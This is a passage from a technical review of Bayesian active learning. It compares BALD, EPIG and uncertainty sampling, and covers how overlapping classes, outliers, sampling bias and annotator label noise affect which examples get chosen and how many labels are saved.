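Researchers disagree about how to judge whether the two kinds of uncertainty have been separated. According to de Jong and colleagues, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found that the two estimates were strongly correlated across examples, at 0.88 or more on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 or more on ImageNet, and took this as a sign that the separation had failed. de Jong and colleagues reply that ambiguous examples may also be the ones a model has learned least about, in which case even perfect estimates would be correlated. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, as in the shuffling test. When an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet was tested this way, its BALD score did well, with a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise. Its average entropy failed the matching test because it changed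 with the size of the training set.

The correlation matters for active learning whichever side is right. If examples with a high average entropy also tend to have high BALD scores, BALD will select many ambiguous examples, even if each score is correct. The shuffling test cannot rule this out because it tracks the average score as noise rises across a whole dataset, whereas an acquisition function compares examples within one pool. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation across a dataset does not guarantee good separation for individual examples.

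### A pool full of ambiguous digits

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, addressed the question more directly with a pool in which almost every example was ambiguous. It held 1,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 60,000 artificial ones that could reasonably carry more than one label. They called this mixture Dirty-MNIST. Each method started from 20 ordinary digits and acquired five labels per round until it had 300.

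Accuracy peaked at only about 50% when examples were chosen by the entropy of a single network. The paper's own method reached 70% with 240 labels. It fits a Gaussian to each class in the network's feature space and picks the examples where the density is lowest, so ambiguity alone does not raise an example's score. An ensemble of three networks also performed well when it selected by mutual information, which is the BALD score computed across the ensemble. When the same ensemble selected by predictive entropy, it fell behind the feature-space method, and the gap widened as the labelled set grew.

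On a pool of ordinary digits, the same ensemble needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy with BALD and 185 with predictive entropy. Subtracting the average entropy helped even there, and it helped more when the pool was full of ambiguous digits. This is good evidence that BALD can resist overlap when its models disagree because of what they have yet to learn. The experiment did not test dropout or random selection, and without random selection it cannot show how much of BALD's advantage came from predictive entropy being a poor rule.

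The absence of dropout matters because an ensemble and a set of dropout passes disagree for different reasons. Young derives the exact disagreement for an ensemble of linear models that have more parameters than training examples and are trained until they fit noiseless data perfectly. The variance of their predictions at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x in directions the training inputs never covered. If the training inputs cover every direction of x, the models agree completely. The formula does not depend on the labels, so in this setting an ensemble has no tendency to disagree about ambiguous examples. Dropout still removes units for familiar inputs, and in the 36-unit example that was enough to give the ambiguous image the highest score.

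The same formula shows that an ensemble's disagreement is not a reliable measure of its epistemic uncertainty, because doubling the starting weights quadruples the variance without changing the data. Young also proves that disagreement can vanish when it should not. In one experiment, a hidden switch like the one described earlier set the label's probability to 0.9 or 0.1, and the correct score was 0.368 throughout. An ensemble of eight networks gave 0.231 after 10 training steps. After 30,000 steps it gave 0.00035, because all eight had learned to predict the average, 0.5. A well-trained ensemble would therefore have ignored an example that exact BALD would have given high priority. The proof covers networks trained on many datasets drawn from the same source, but not dropout. Even so, the Dirty-MNIST result depends on how the researchers trained their three networks as well as on the BALD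 formula.

### How strong is the case?

Dropout BALD may favour examples from overlapping classes, but this evidence does not establish that it generally does. The formula implies such a preference if the logits scatter about equally for clear and ambiguous examples. However, the shuffling experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that the scatter can fall as labels become noisier, and the selections on MNIST do not match the classes that a fully trained network finds hard. The brain recordings do suggest a preference for overlap, as do the pretrained networks, though those did not use dropout. Wang and Wang's explanation that overlapping classes misled BALD on their aircraft signals is therefore plausible, but their accuracy figures alone cannot confirm it.

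A practitioner can check the condition on a pool without labelling anything, because the dropout passes that produce the BALD scores also give the mean and variance of each example's logits. If the variance is much the same at every level of confidence, BALD is little more than uncertainty sampling on that pool. If it is clearly smaller for the uncertain examples, the subtraction is at least partly working as intended. A more demanding test is to run dropout BALD on a pool like Dirty-MNIST, alongside an ensemble and random selection, and count how many ambiguous digits each selects.

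## Why can even an exact BALD score choose irrelevant outliers?

BALD can select outliers even without the overlapping classes and noisy samples that Wang and Wang suspected were the cause in their aircraft signals. As Bickford Smith and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, the score measures what a label would reveal about the model's parameters, regardless of which inputs the model will later have to classify.

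BALD's formula doesn't include how common each kind of example is in the pool, so an example with thousands of near neighbours can score the same as one with none. Plausible models mostly agree near the labelled data because they all fit the same labels. Far from that data, the labels don't constrain them, so a flexible model stays close to its prior and its plausible versions disagree. An isolated outlier can therefore have one of the highest scores in the pool. Its label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but only the part that concerns a region where the classifier makes hardly any predictions.

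How much this matters depends on the model. On the sheet of circles and crosses, a straight line that passes near the isolated point at the top also runs through the strip below, so the point's label helps determine predictions elsewhere. A model with a flexible boundary could fit the same label by changing its predictions only near the top edge. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that in linear models, less uncertainty about the parameters usually means less uncertainty about predictions in general. Their criticism concerns neural networks and other models in which this connection is weaker.

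### A Gaussian-process example

They illustrate the argument with a regression problem with an exact solution. The unknown function θ has a Gaussian-process prior with variance 1 at every input, and the correlation between its values at x and x′ is exp(−(x−x′)²). Each label is the function's value plus noise of variance 1. The aim is to predict the function at inputs between 0 and 1.

For a single label in this problem, the score is

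BALD(x) = ½ ln(1 + v(x)),

where v(x) is the variance of θ(x) given the labels so far. Before any labels arrive, v is 1 everywhere, so a label at 0.5 and a label at 10 both score 0.347 nats. The label at 0.5 gives between 0.18 and 0.35 nats of information about the function at each point in the target interval. The label at 10 gives less than 10⁻⁷⁰ nats.

The choice gets worse once the learner has a label at 0.5. The score at 1 falls to 0.264, because the function there is now partly known, while the score at 10 is still 0.347. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) point out in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, that in such a problem the score is highest infinitely far from the data.

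Bickford Smith and colleagues construct an extreme case by placing M labels at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². These inputs are so far apart that their labels are almost independent, so the information from each adds up. The total approaches 0.347 × M nats, or about 3.5 nats for ten labels at 10, 20, …, 100. As M grows, the information about θ rises without limit, while the information about any prediction between 0 and 1 falls to zero. Real pools don't look like this, but the example rules out any general guarantee that maximising BALD will improve the predictions that matter.

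### Bigger pools, worse choices

To see whether the problem arises in less extreme conditions, the researchers ran an experiment with two-dimensional inputs and two classes. They drew the pool and test inputs from the same Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The classes met along a smooth curve, and the labels were uncertain only in a band about 0.2 high around it. The model was a Gaussian-process classifier, and each BALD score used 5,000 samples from its approximate posterior. They did 100 runs for each selection rule, each starting with two labelled inputs per class and ending at 50 labels.

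With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did far worse than random selection and tended to choose inputs at the extreme edges of the data. In a separate comparison of pool sizes, its accuracy fell as the pool grew.

The distribution they used shows how a larger pool can do this. Half of all inputs lie within 1.13 units of the centre. About 0.7% lie more than 5 units away, which is about 7 inputs in a pool of 1,000 and 700 in a pool of 100,000. The model treats inputs more than three units apart as almost unrelated, so labels from the far region barely affect its predictions near the centre. But wherever the model has no nearby labels, its exact BALD score is about 0.48 nats out of a possible 0.693. The larger pool has enough remote inputs to use up the whole budget. Random selection is unaffected, since a bigger sample from the same distribution has the same proportion of remote inputs.

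This failure can occur only if the pool contains some very unusual inputs, but it doesn't require wrong labels, heavy class overlap or a difference between the pool and the test data. The heavy tails supplied such inputs here, and material collected from the web is likely to contain them too. BALD's failure to beat random selection in visual question answering also suggests that outliers can hurt its performance, although the outliers there came in groups. K-center greedy also tends to select remote inputs.

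Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that removing outliers before selection starts would require knowing in advance which examples are relevant. Rarity is a poor guide to relevance, because an unusual image may share features with common ones, so that its label is informative about them. Unusual examples are also surprisingly hard to recognise from a density estimate when inputs are high-dimensional.

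### Scoring predictions instead of parameters

Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It requires a target distribution, which describes the inputs that the model will have to classify. Let x* be an input drawn at random from that distribution and y* its unknown label. Then

EPIG(x) = E_{x*} E_y ( H[y* | x*, D] − H[y* | x*, x, y, D] ).

This is how much the label of x is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label of a random target input, or equivalently, the mutual information between the two labels, averaged over target inputs. Maximising it also minimises the loss the model expects on target inputs after one more label, where the loss is the negative log probability of the correct class. MacKay proposed a similar score for a fixed set of inputs in 1992, but it received little attention.

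Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, prove that EPIG is never larger than BALD. This holds because the labels of x and x* are independent once the parameters are known, so one label gives information about the other only through the parameters. They describe EPIG as a "filtered" version of BALD that keeps only the information relevant to the predictions of interest.

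The estimate uses the same kind of samples as BALD. With T dropout passes and M target inputs, it takes three steps:

1. For each target input, multiply the candidate's class probabilities by the target's class probabilities within each pass, and average the products over the passes. This gives a joint probability for every pair of labels.
2. Compute the mutual information of that joint distribution.
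3. Average the result over the M target inputs.

The candidate in the earlier table whose four passes gave 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a BALD score of 0.368. Suppose a target input gets the same four values in the same order. The joint probability that both labels are the first class is then 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent, and the mutual information is 0.222 nats. Suppose a second target gets 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The passes disagree about it just as strongly, but the joint probability is 0.25 and the mutual information is zero. Learning the candidate's label would make some models less likely without changing the prediction for this second target. If half the target inputs were like the first and half like the second, the candidate's EPIG would be 0.111.

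The calculation works only if each pass uses the same dropout mask for the candidate and the target. Standard dropout draws a new mask for every example, which would remove the dependence between their predictions.

EPIG also takes more computation than BALD. The work per candidate grows with M × T, compared with T for BALD. It also grows with the square of the number of classes, because every pair of labels needs a probability. With ten classes and 100 target inputs, EPIG needs 1,000 times as much arithmetic per candidate, although the outputs of the network passes can be stored and reused. Computing the score doesn't require retraining, unlike in some older methods that try out every possible label.

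### Results on three versions of MNIST

In the synthetic experiment, EPIG performed well with the pool of 100,000. Bickford Smith and colleagues then tested it on three small public datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, using both a random forest and a dropout network. Over 20 repetitions, EPIG beat BALD after 300 labels in some cases and matched it in the others.

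They also built three pools from MNIST and used a convolutional network with a dropout rate of 0.5:

| Version | Pool | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 4,000 images of each digit | Recognise all ten digits, equally common |
| Unbalanced | 400 images of each digit from 0 to 4, and 4,000 of each from 5 to 9 | Recognise all ten digits, equally common |
| Redundant | 4,000 images of each digit | Tell 1s from 7s |

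In the redundant version, four-fifths of the pool is irrelevant, and any digit other than 1 or 7 receives the label "neither". EPIG outperformed BALD and random selection on all three versions, by far the largest margin being on the redundant one. Because the irrelevant digits in that pool are common, this experiment tests whether a rule avoids irrelevant examples but provides little evidence about rare ones. The synthetic experiment provides better evidence about isolated outliers.

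These runs gave EPIG a sample of inputs that matched the test data, which BALD could not use, so the researchers repeated them with less information. In one set, EPIG was given only how common each class would be in the test data, and it used the model's own predictions to reweight the pool to match. In another, it drew its target inputs from the pool. EPIG still performed strongly in both, even on the redundant pool.

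Drawing EPIG's target inputs from the pool should work well against isolated outliers, because one input in 100,000 has almost no weight in the average over targets. It protects less against collective outliers. If the model cannot learn to answer a quarter of the questions in the pool, about a quarter of the targets will be such questions too, and EPIG's score will include any expected information gain about them.

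### Later tests

The follow-up by Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth suggests that the model matters as much as the score. They trained an encoder, which turns images into features, on unlabelled data, then kept it fixed and used active learning only for a small classifier on top. BALD convincingly beat random selection in only two of four encoder-classifier combinations on MNIST, while EPIG was more consistent. But on the redundant version of MNIST, and on a similar version of CIFAR-10, both BALD and EPIG gave large gains over random selection. BALD can therefore do well even in a pool full of irrelevant images. EPIG also gave a substantial improvement on ImageNet photographs sorted into eleven broad classes.

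A test by a separate group supports the change from BALD to EPIG. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, compared eleven Bayesian selection methods on 11 datasets of images, text and tables, with three label budgets. All the methods used Bayesian logistic regression, on features from pretrained models for the images and text. When each method took its highest-scoring examples, EPIG was best or statistically tied for best in 68% of comparisons, against 33% for BALD. Another version of EPIG, which avoids near-duplicates by using guessed labels for the examples already in the batch when choosing the next one, was best or tied in more than 99%. Hu and Mussmann reduced all the image and text problems to two classes to limit computation.

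The information calculation may not be necessary. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) adapted EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data, which make predictions from labelled rows without further training. The method adds a row with a hypothetical label and checks how the predictions for the target inputs change. Over 20 datasets, it had the best average result at the full budget, usually 100 labels. But a much simpler rule, which finds the target inputs with the least certain predictions and labels the pool example nearest to each, was statistically indistinguishable from it and took about an eighth of the time. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which inputs the model will be used on. Both methods used the test inputs themselves as targets, which many practitioners won't have, and the study did not include BALD.

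Frey also found that EPIG's advantage came late. For roughly the first 50 labels, a rule that spread its choices over the uncertain half of the pool did better, probably because the model's early predictions were too poor to guide selection.

### What EPIG leaves out

EPIG measures only the benefit of the next label, but information about parameters can also help later. In *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian processes that also had to learn their own settings, such as how quickly the function varies. Using BALD to choose inputs that were informative about those settings gave well-calibrated predictions but larger errors. A rule that only reduced the variance of predictions gave small errors but poorer calibration. Only a combination of EPIG and BALD consistently ranked in the top two on both measures.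 *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that seeking information about parameters is still often better than random selection.

EPIG also treats every class as equally important. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) weighted errors on two classes 50 times as heavily as errors on the others. A weighted version of EPIG achieved a lower weighted loss than standard EPIG.

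A more serious limit for dropout users is that EPIG relies on the same passes as BALD. The proof that EPIG cannot exceed BALD also applies to their estimates when both use the same passes, so if every pass makes the same wrong prediction for an example, both scores are zero. EPIG can therefore reject an irrelevant example that BALD would have chosen, but it cannot identify a useful one on which the passes all agree. This can happen far from the data. A Gaussian process returns to its prior there, but dropout passes may still agree, so dropout BALD may choose fewer outliers than the exact score, or different ones.

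In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) show how unreliable such uncertainty can be. They trained models to predict properties of crystals, leaving out every compound that contained fluorine. The average error in formation energy was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar materials and 1.091 on fluorine compounds. They then added fluorine compounds to the training data, starting with those on which an ensemble of five networks disagreed most. This was no better than random selection until they had added about 20% of the available compounds. With random forests and boosted trees, random selection did as well or better throughout.

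These were regression problems, and the study did not compute BALD. But when predictions are Gaussian and the noise is constant, ranking by variance gives the same order as BALD, as the formula in the Gaussian-process example shows. Dale and colleagues attribute the failure to uncertainty estimates that did not match the models' errors away from the training data. Correcting the estimates using errors on familiar materials generally did not improve selection, though one of the corrections only rescaled the uncertainties, which leaves the order of selection almost unchanged. The ensemble may also have correctly identified the strangest fluorine compounds, whose labels did little to help predict the others. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and EPIG would help only if the second is right.

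## What happens to a classifier trained on labels from the overlap region?

Labels from an overlap region can waste the labeling budget. Penzel and colleagues prove that they can also leave a classifier permanently with the wrong boundary, even if every label is correct. The proof covers uncertainty sampling with a very simple classifier but not BALD, so whether the result holds for BALD depends on which parts of the argument still apply.

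### A boundary halfway between two means

Each input is a single number. The classifier assumes that its two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same variance. It estimates each class's mean from the labelled examples and puts the boundary halfway between the two means. Whether it uses confidence, margin or entropy, the learner next picks the example exactly on the current boundary, and it can always obtain one there.

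Suppose the learner starts with three examples per class, the estimated means are −1 and 1, and the best boundary is 0. The first query is at 0. If the annotator puts it in the first class, that class's mean moves to (3 × −1 + 0)/4 = −0.75 and the boundary moves to 0.125. If the annotator also puts the next query, at 0.125, in the first class, the mean moves to (4 × −0.75 + 0.125)/5 = −0.575 and the boundary to 0.2125.

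Every query lies between the two means, so its label pulls one mean inwards and leaves the other where it was. The gap between them has gone from 2 to 1.75 to 1.575, and it can never grow. If the class that receives the label already has n examples, the gap shrinks by a factor of

1 − 1/(2(n+1)).

After t queries, n is at most t + 3, so the factor is at most 1 − 1/(2(t+4)) and its logarithm is below −1/(2(t+4)). These bounds sum to −∞, as in a harmonic series, so the gap shrinks to zero. Both estimated means and the boundary therefore converge to a single point, whatever the true classes look like.

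If the classes do not overlap, that point is the best boundary. Any example to the right of 0 then belongs to the second class, so it cannot pull the first mean past 0, and the same holds in reverse on the left. With overlap, examples on either side can have either label. A run of first-class labels can pull the first mean past 0, and the boundary can then never return to 0 because the gap only shrinks inwards. From the starting point above, this would take ten first-class labels in a row, but a much smaller imbalance is enough once the gap is narrow.

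The labels tend to correct such a drift. If the true classes are normal distributions centred at −1 and 1 with variance 0.76, about 64% of queries at 0.2125 get a second-class label, which moves the boundary back to the left. But each label moves the boundary less than the one before. If the labels alternate for 500 queries, the gap shrinks to about 0.026, and the next label moves the boundary by less than 0.00003. With the same number of labels, a randomly drawn example one unit from its class mean would move it by about 0.002. Under uncertainty sampling, the boundary therefore settles before the randomness in the labels has averaged out.

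### How often the boundary gets stuck

To estimate how likely this is, Penzel and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 500 queries each and recorded how often the best boundary still lay between the two estimated means. They used pairs of normal distributions centred at ±1 or ±3, with variances from 0.1 to 10. The share of runs that could still reach the best boundary fell as queries accumulated, and fell further when the classes were less separate. Four pairs with different centres and variances but the same overlap, about 0.25, gave similar curves. The results suggest that the share eventually falls to zero whenever the classes overlap, but Penzel and colleagues have not proved this.

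They then compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling over 10,000 runs, measuring how much the boundary varied from run to run. Uncertainty sampling did better when the classes were adjacent uniform distributions that didn't overlap. When the classes were normal distributions with the same means and variances as the uniform ones, uncertainty sampling was slightly better for the first few queries. Its variance then settled at a higher level because different runs got stuck in different places, while the variance under random sampling approaches zero. The normal classes overlap by only about 0.08, so uncertainty sampling can fail even when the classes are not heavily mixed.

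The results were nearly identical when the learner had to choose from a pool of 25,000 examples, although the proof no longer strictly applies because the nearest available example may lie outside the gap.

However, a misplaced boundary may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the problem with variance 0.76, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.2125 raises the error by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the two classes are almost equally common between those points. The simulations clearly show that the classifier fails to converge to the best boundary, but they measure only the boundary's position, not the resulting loss of accuracy.

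### Would another classifier get stuck?

The classifier gets stuck because it treats its labelled set as a random draw from each class. It estimates each class's mean by averaging the positions of that class's labelled examples, which works well when they are drawn at random but not when they are chosen for being on the boundary. Any rule that selects by position, including BALD, would distort these estimates. For instance, a rule that preferred remote examples would pull the estimated means outwards.

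Logistic regression models only the probability of each label at a given input, so it makes no assumption about where the labelled examples come from. Suppose an annotator labels 100 examples at 0.2125, and about 36 belong to the first class and 64 to the second. If the learner adds these to the original three examples per class, the estimated means become about 0.12 and 0.25. The midpoint classifier then puts its boundary at 0.18 and can no longer reach 0. Logistic regression uses the 36:64 split, which indicates that the point where the classes are equally likely lies further left. To estimate how much further, it also needs labels at other points, because examples at a single point don't show how quickly the odds change.

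Penzel and colleagues state that logistic regression gives the same boundary as their classifier in this problem. That is true in the long run when the labeled examples are chosen at random, but it need not hold when they are queried near the boundary. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, analyze a two-stage version of uncertainty sampling. The learner fits logistic regression to a random seed set, labels the examples closest to the resulting boundary along with a small random share, and fits the final classifier to this second batch. They prove that if the model gives the right label probabilities in a thin band around the best boundary, the classifier converges to the same parameters as it would with randomly chosen examples. Overlap alone therefore does not make boundary queries misleading.

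Text classification experiments provide some practical evidence for the distinction. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* tested uncertainty sampling with Naive Bayes, which models how words are distributed within each class, and with FastText, a small neural classifier.

The 2019 paper reports that Naive Bayes was sensitive to how many rounds the learner divided the same label budget into. The examples chosen with FastText were also far from a random sample. But they largely coincided with the support vectors of a separate classifier, which determine its boundary, so a biased labelled set can still be useful.

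Penzel and colleagues call their work a first step towards explaining the poor results of uncertainty sampling with deep networks. They note that the last layer of an image classifier amounts to logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers extract. But that layer models labels given features and, unlike their classifier, does not average positions. Mussmann and Liang's proof does not settle the question for deep networks either, because the features change during training and the model may be wrong near the boundary.

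### Boundary queries with the wrong model

Sampling bias can also mislead a classifier when the classes do not overlap. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example with four groups of points on a line and a classifier that can only choose a threshold and label everything to its right as positive. From left to right, the groups are 45% of the data, all negative; 5%, all positive; 5%, half negative and half positive; and 45%, all positive.

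A small random seed set will probably come from the two large groups, which puts the first threshold in the third group. Every later query then falls in that group, and the threshold settles at its middle. The error there is 5%, because the classifier gets the whole second group wrong. A threshold to the left of the second group would have an error of 2.5%, but the learner never queries that group. Ten random labels would miss the second group about 60% of the time, and 60 labels would miss it about 5% of the time.

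Exact BALD could fail in the same way. Under a threshold model with noise-free labels, one negative label from the third group rules out every threshold further left, so all the remaining models wrongly classify the second group as negative. The algorithms that Dasgupta recommends keep every classifier whose error so far is close to the lowest and query points where these classifiers' predictions differ, so they continue to query the second group.

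The bias sometimes improves accuracy. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) examines classifiers that minimise a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Labelling randomly chosen examples leads to the parameters with the lowest average loss, which also depends on examples far from the boundary. Labelling examples near the boundary moves the parameters, on average, in a direction that lowers the error rate. If the model is misspecified, the parameters with the lowest loss may not have the lowest error rate, so uncertainty sampling can end up more accurate than training on all the data.

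The error rate can have several local minima. In a simulation with four clusters, the minima had errors of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, while random sampling reached about 20%. Uncertainty sampling ended in any of the four, depending on its two starting examples. Mussmann and Liang conclude that a learner needs a sufficiently large seed set, not just one example per class. In Penzel and colleagues' problem with two normal distributions, by contrast, the error has a single minimum as the threshold moves, so a classifier of this kind would tend to move back towards it.

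Another remedy is to correct for the bias. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner requests each label with some probability p and weights it by 1/p in training. On average, the weighted loss then matches the loss on the full data, and the classifier converges to the best one available as long as p never falls below some fixed positive value. On handwritten 3s and 5s, this method performed about as well as training on every label while requesting fewer than a third of them. A rule that always takes the top-scoring examples cannot use this correction, because it gives all other examples a probability of zero. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* cites doubts about whether such weights have much effect in deep networks.

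### How noise limits the savings

Even when boundary queries do not mislead the classifier, overlap reduces the number of labels they can save. In their paper on data efficiency, Mussmann and Liang compare how many labels random sampling and uncertainty sampling need to reach a given error. For logistic regression, a label's information about the position of the boundary is proportional to q(1−q), where q is the probability of one class at that input. This product is 1/4 on the boundary and close to zero where the class is clear. With random sampling, the average information per label is proportional to the mean of q(1−q) over all the data.

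If the predicted probabilities are right on average, the final error is the average of whichever is smaller, q or 1−q. The product q(1−q) always lies between half of that smaller number and the whole of it. Dividing 1/4 by its average gives

1/(4 × error) < saving < 1/(2 × error).

With a final error of 1%, uncertainty sampling would need 25 to 50 times fewer labels. That factor falls to between 2.5 and 5 at 10% error, and to between 1 and 2 at 25%. The formula holds when the number of labels is large and the data are symmetric about the boundary, with position along the boundary independent of distance from it.

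On 21 real datasets with two classes, the saving had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the final error, and it was at least threefold wherever the error was below 10%. In a simulation with two normally distributed classes, the saving never reached 1.1 times when the classes were 1.6 standard deviations apart. When they were 4.6 standard deviations apart, about 200 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling were as useful as 1,000 chosen at random. Mussmann and Liang also cite deep-network results in which the saving falls as the error rises, from sixfold on MNIST at 1% error to twofold on CIFAR-10 at 10% and none on CIFAR-100 at 35%. The MNIST saving is far below the 25-fold saving that the formula would give, so it is safer to use the formula to identify promising datasets than to predict the size of the saving. Mussmann and Liang suggest labelling at random until the test error falls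 below 10% and only then switching to uncertainty sampling.

Agnostic active learning theory, which doesn't assume that the model is right, leads to a similar conclusion. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that for some data every active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels to bring its error within ε of η, the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifier type is. The corresponding figure for random labelling is dη/ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two figures are 100d and 1,000d, ignoring constants. Halving ε quadruples both, whereas a binary search on cleanly separated classes needs only one more label.

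The proof uses one very common input with an obvious label and several rare inputs whose labels are close to coin flips. With the figures above, each rare input has its more common label about 58% of the time, and identifying that label takes on the order of 150 labels per input. An active learner can skip the common input, which would make up about three-quarters of a random sample, but it still needs repeated labels for the rare ones. The same difficulty arises in an overlap region wherever the two classes are almost equally likely.

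Despite these limits, some saving is always possible in theory. Hanneke (2025) proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that, for every type of classifier, the leading term in the number of labels is smaller than for random labelling by a factor proportional to η. Earlier general results contained an extra factor that could cancel this gain. The guarantee applies only to an algorithm designed for the purpose, and does not extend to uncertainty sampling or BALD.

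Larger savings are possible under other assumptions. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which an active learner with a correct model of the label probabilities needs exponentially fewer labels than a passive one. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, lets the classifier abstain from uncertain predictions at a controlled penalty, and obtains exponential savings without assuming low noise. Such a classifier does not have to identify the more common class where the classes are almost evenly mixed. The lower bound also relies on inputs whose labels vary. The savings may be greater if each input has a fixed label and the errors come only from the limits of the classifier, as in Dasgupta's four groups, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) leaves that question open.

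## How much harm do wrong labels on uncertain examples do?

Labels from an overlap region can be unhelpful even when they are correct. Annotators also make mistakes, perhaps more often on the difficult examples that uncertainty sampling selects. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) separates two ways this could hurt. A selection rule may collect a larger share of wrong labels (exposure), and wrong labels near the boundary may do more damage than the same number elsewhere (location). Labelling difficult examples more carefully would reduce an exposure problem, but a location problem would be a fault of the selection rule itself.

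### Exposure in numbers

Suppose 20% of a pool is difficult, and annotators mislabel 30% of the difficult examples and 2.5% of the rest. A random sample of 100 would have about 8 wrong labels, 6 among the 20 difficult examples and 2 among the 80 easy ones. A rule that takes 80 of its 100 examples from the difficult part would get about 24 wrong labels, three times as many. A practitioner who audited a random sample of the pool would find an error rate of about 8% and might not realise that about a quarter of the labels collected with the rule were wrong.

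If annotators mislabelled 8% of examples everywhere, both rules would collect 8 wrong labels in every 100. Exposure to wrong labels is a problem only when a rule concentrates on the examples that annotators get wrong. Whether BALD does so depends partly on whether its dropout estimate favours overlapping classes, which is unsettled.

A label can be worth collecting even if it is often wrong. In the measure that Mussmann and Liang use for logistic regression, a correct label carries information proportional to q(1−q), where q is the probability of one class. If annotators flip labels at a rate e, a label on the boundary keeps only (1−2e)² of that information, which is 16% when e is 0.3. If q is 0.5 for the difficult examples above and 0.95 for the easy ones, the rule's 100 choices would carry 2.4 times as much information as 100 random ones, provided all labels were correct. With the error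 rates above, they carry only 1.2 times as much, and the advantage would disappear if annotators got about 33% of the difficult examples wrong. These figures assume that the learner knows the error rates, but few learners do.

### An experiment that separates the two

Uy compared margin sampling with random sampling on three public two-class datasets, using logistic regression as the classifier. Each run started with 20 correct labels and added five at a time up to 120, and Uy did 100 paired runs per dataset. The main outcome was balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), averaged over the whole learning curve.

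Uniform noise flipped every label with the same probability. Difficulty-dependent noise flipped labels more often on examples where a separate random forest's prediction was closer to even odds. Both kinds flipped the same overall share of the pool's labels, which ranged from 2.5% to 30%.

| Dataset | Examples | Gain over random with correct labels | Did noise on difficult examples cut the gain more than uniform noise? | Did location add harm? |
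|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 1.77 points | Yes, at six of eight rates | Not detected |
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 1.45 points | Not detected | Not detected |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 19,020 | 1.09 points | Not detected | No, and the reverse at two rates |

On the breast cancer data, noise on difficult examples reduced the gain by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than uniform noise did, at overall rates from 2.5% to 20%. The difference was no longer clear at 25% and 30%. The noise formula may explain this, because it keeps every example's error rate below 45%. If the average difficulty were 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an overall rate of 10% would put wrong labels on 1% of the easiest examples and 31% of the hardest. At an overall rate of 30%, those rates would be 24% and 43.5%, much closer to uniform noise.

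To test whether the location of wrong labels matters, Uy ran margin sampling again with uniform noise, this time at a rate that produced the same average share of wrong labels by the end as the concentrated noise did. After correction for multiple tests, there was no sign on any dataset that the classifier did worse when the noise was concentrated near the boundary. On the telescope data, it did 1.38 points better with concentrated noise at an overall noise rate of 10%, and 1.89 points better at 15%.

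Uy does not explain this reversal, but the mathematics of logistic regression gives no reason to expect wrong labels near the boundary to do more harm. Flipping an example's label changes the gradient of the training loss by that example's feature vector, whatever the model predicted. Examples far from the boundary often have larger feature vectors, so a wrong label there can shift the parameters more.

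Margin sampling's average advantage over random sampling was not negative in any condition. Its weakest result was on the breast cancer data with 30% noise concentrated on difficult examples, where it finished 0.24 points behind random sampling at 120 labels. But the confidence interval ran from 1.33 points behind to 0.91 ahead.

On the telescope data, the choice of metric mattered more than the noise. With correct labels, margin sampling finished 1.12 points ahead of random sampling in balanced accuracy. But when the classifier could accept at most 1% of background events as gamma rays, margin sampling's detection rate for real gamma rays was 3.2 points lower than random sampling's, and at a 10% limit it was 9.2 points lower. According to the dataset's documentation, accepting a background event is worse than missing a gamma ray, so random sampling may have been the better choice for the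 telescope even without label noise.

The experiment did not include BALD or deep networks, and all of its noise was simulated. The matching held only on average and only at 120 labels, so wrong labels could have arrived earlier in one condition than in the other. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that boundary errors are always worse, but it is weak evidence that location never matters.

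### Models of annotator error

Earlier work on active learning often assumed that label errors do not depend on the example. Gupta, Sahu and Lin (2019), in *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing*, model an annotator who gives a wrong label with a fixed probability and is equally likely to choose any of the other classes. Under this model, every selection rule gets the same expected share of wrong labels. Their test with crowd workers suggests that real errors are less evenly distributed. Five workers labelled each recording in a collection of sounds, and for some classes the majority vote was still wrong for 10% of the recordings.

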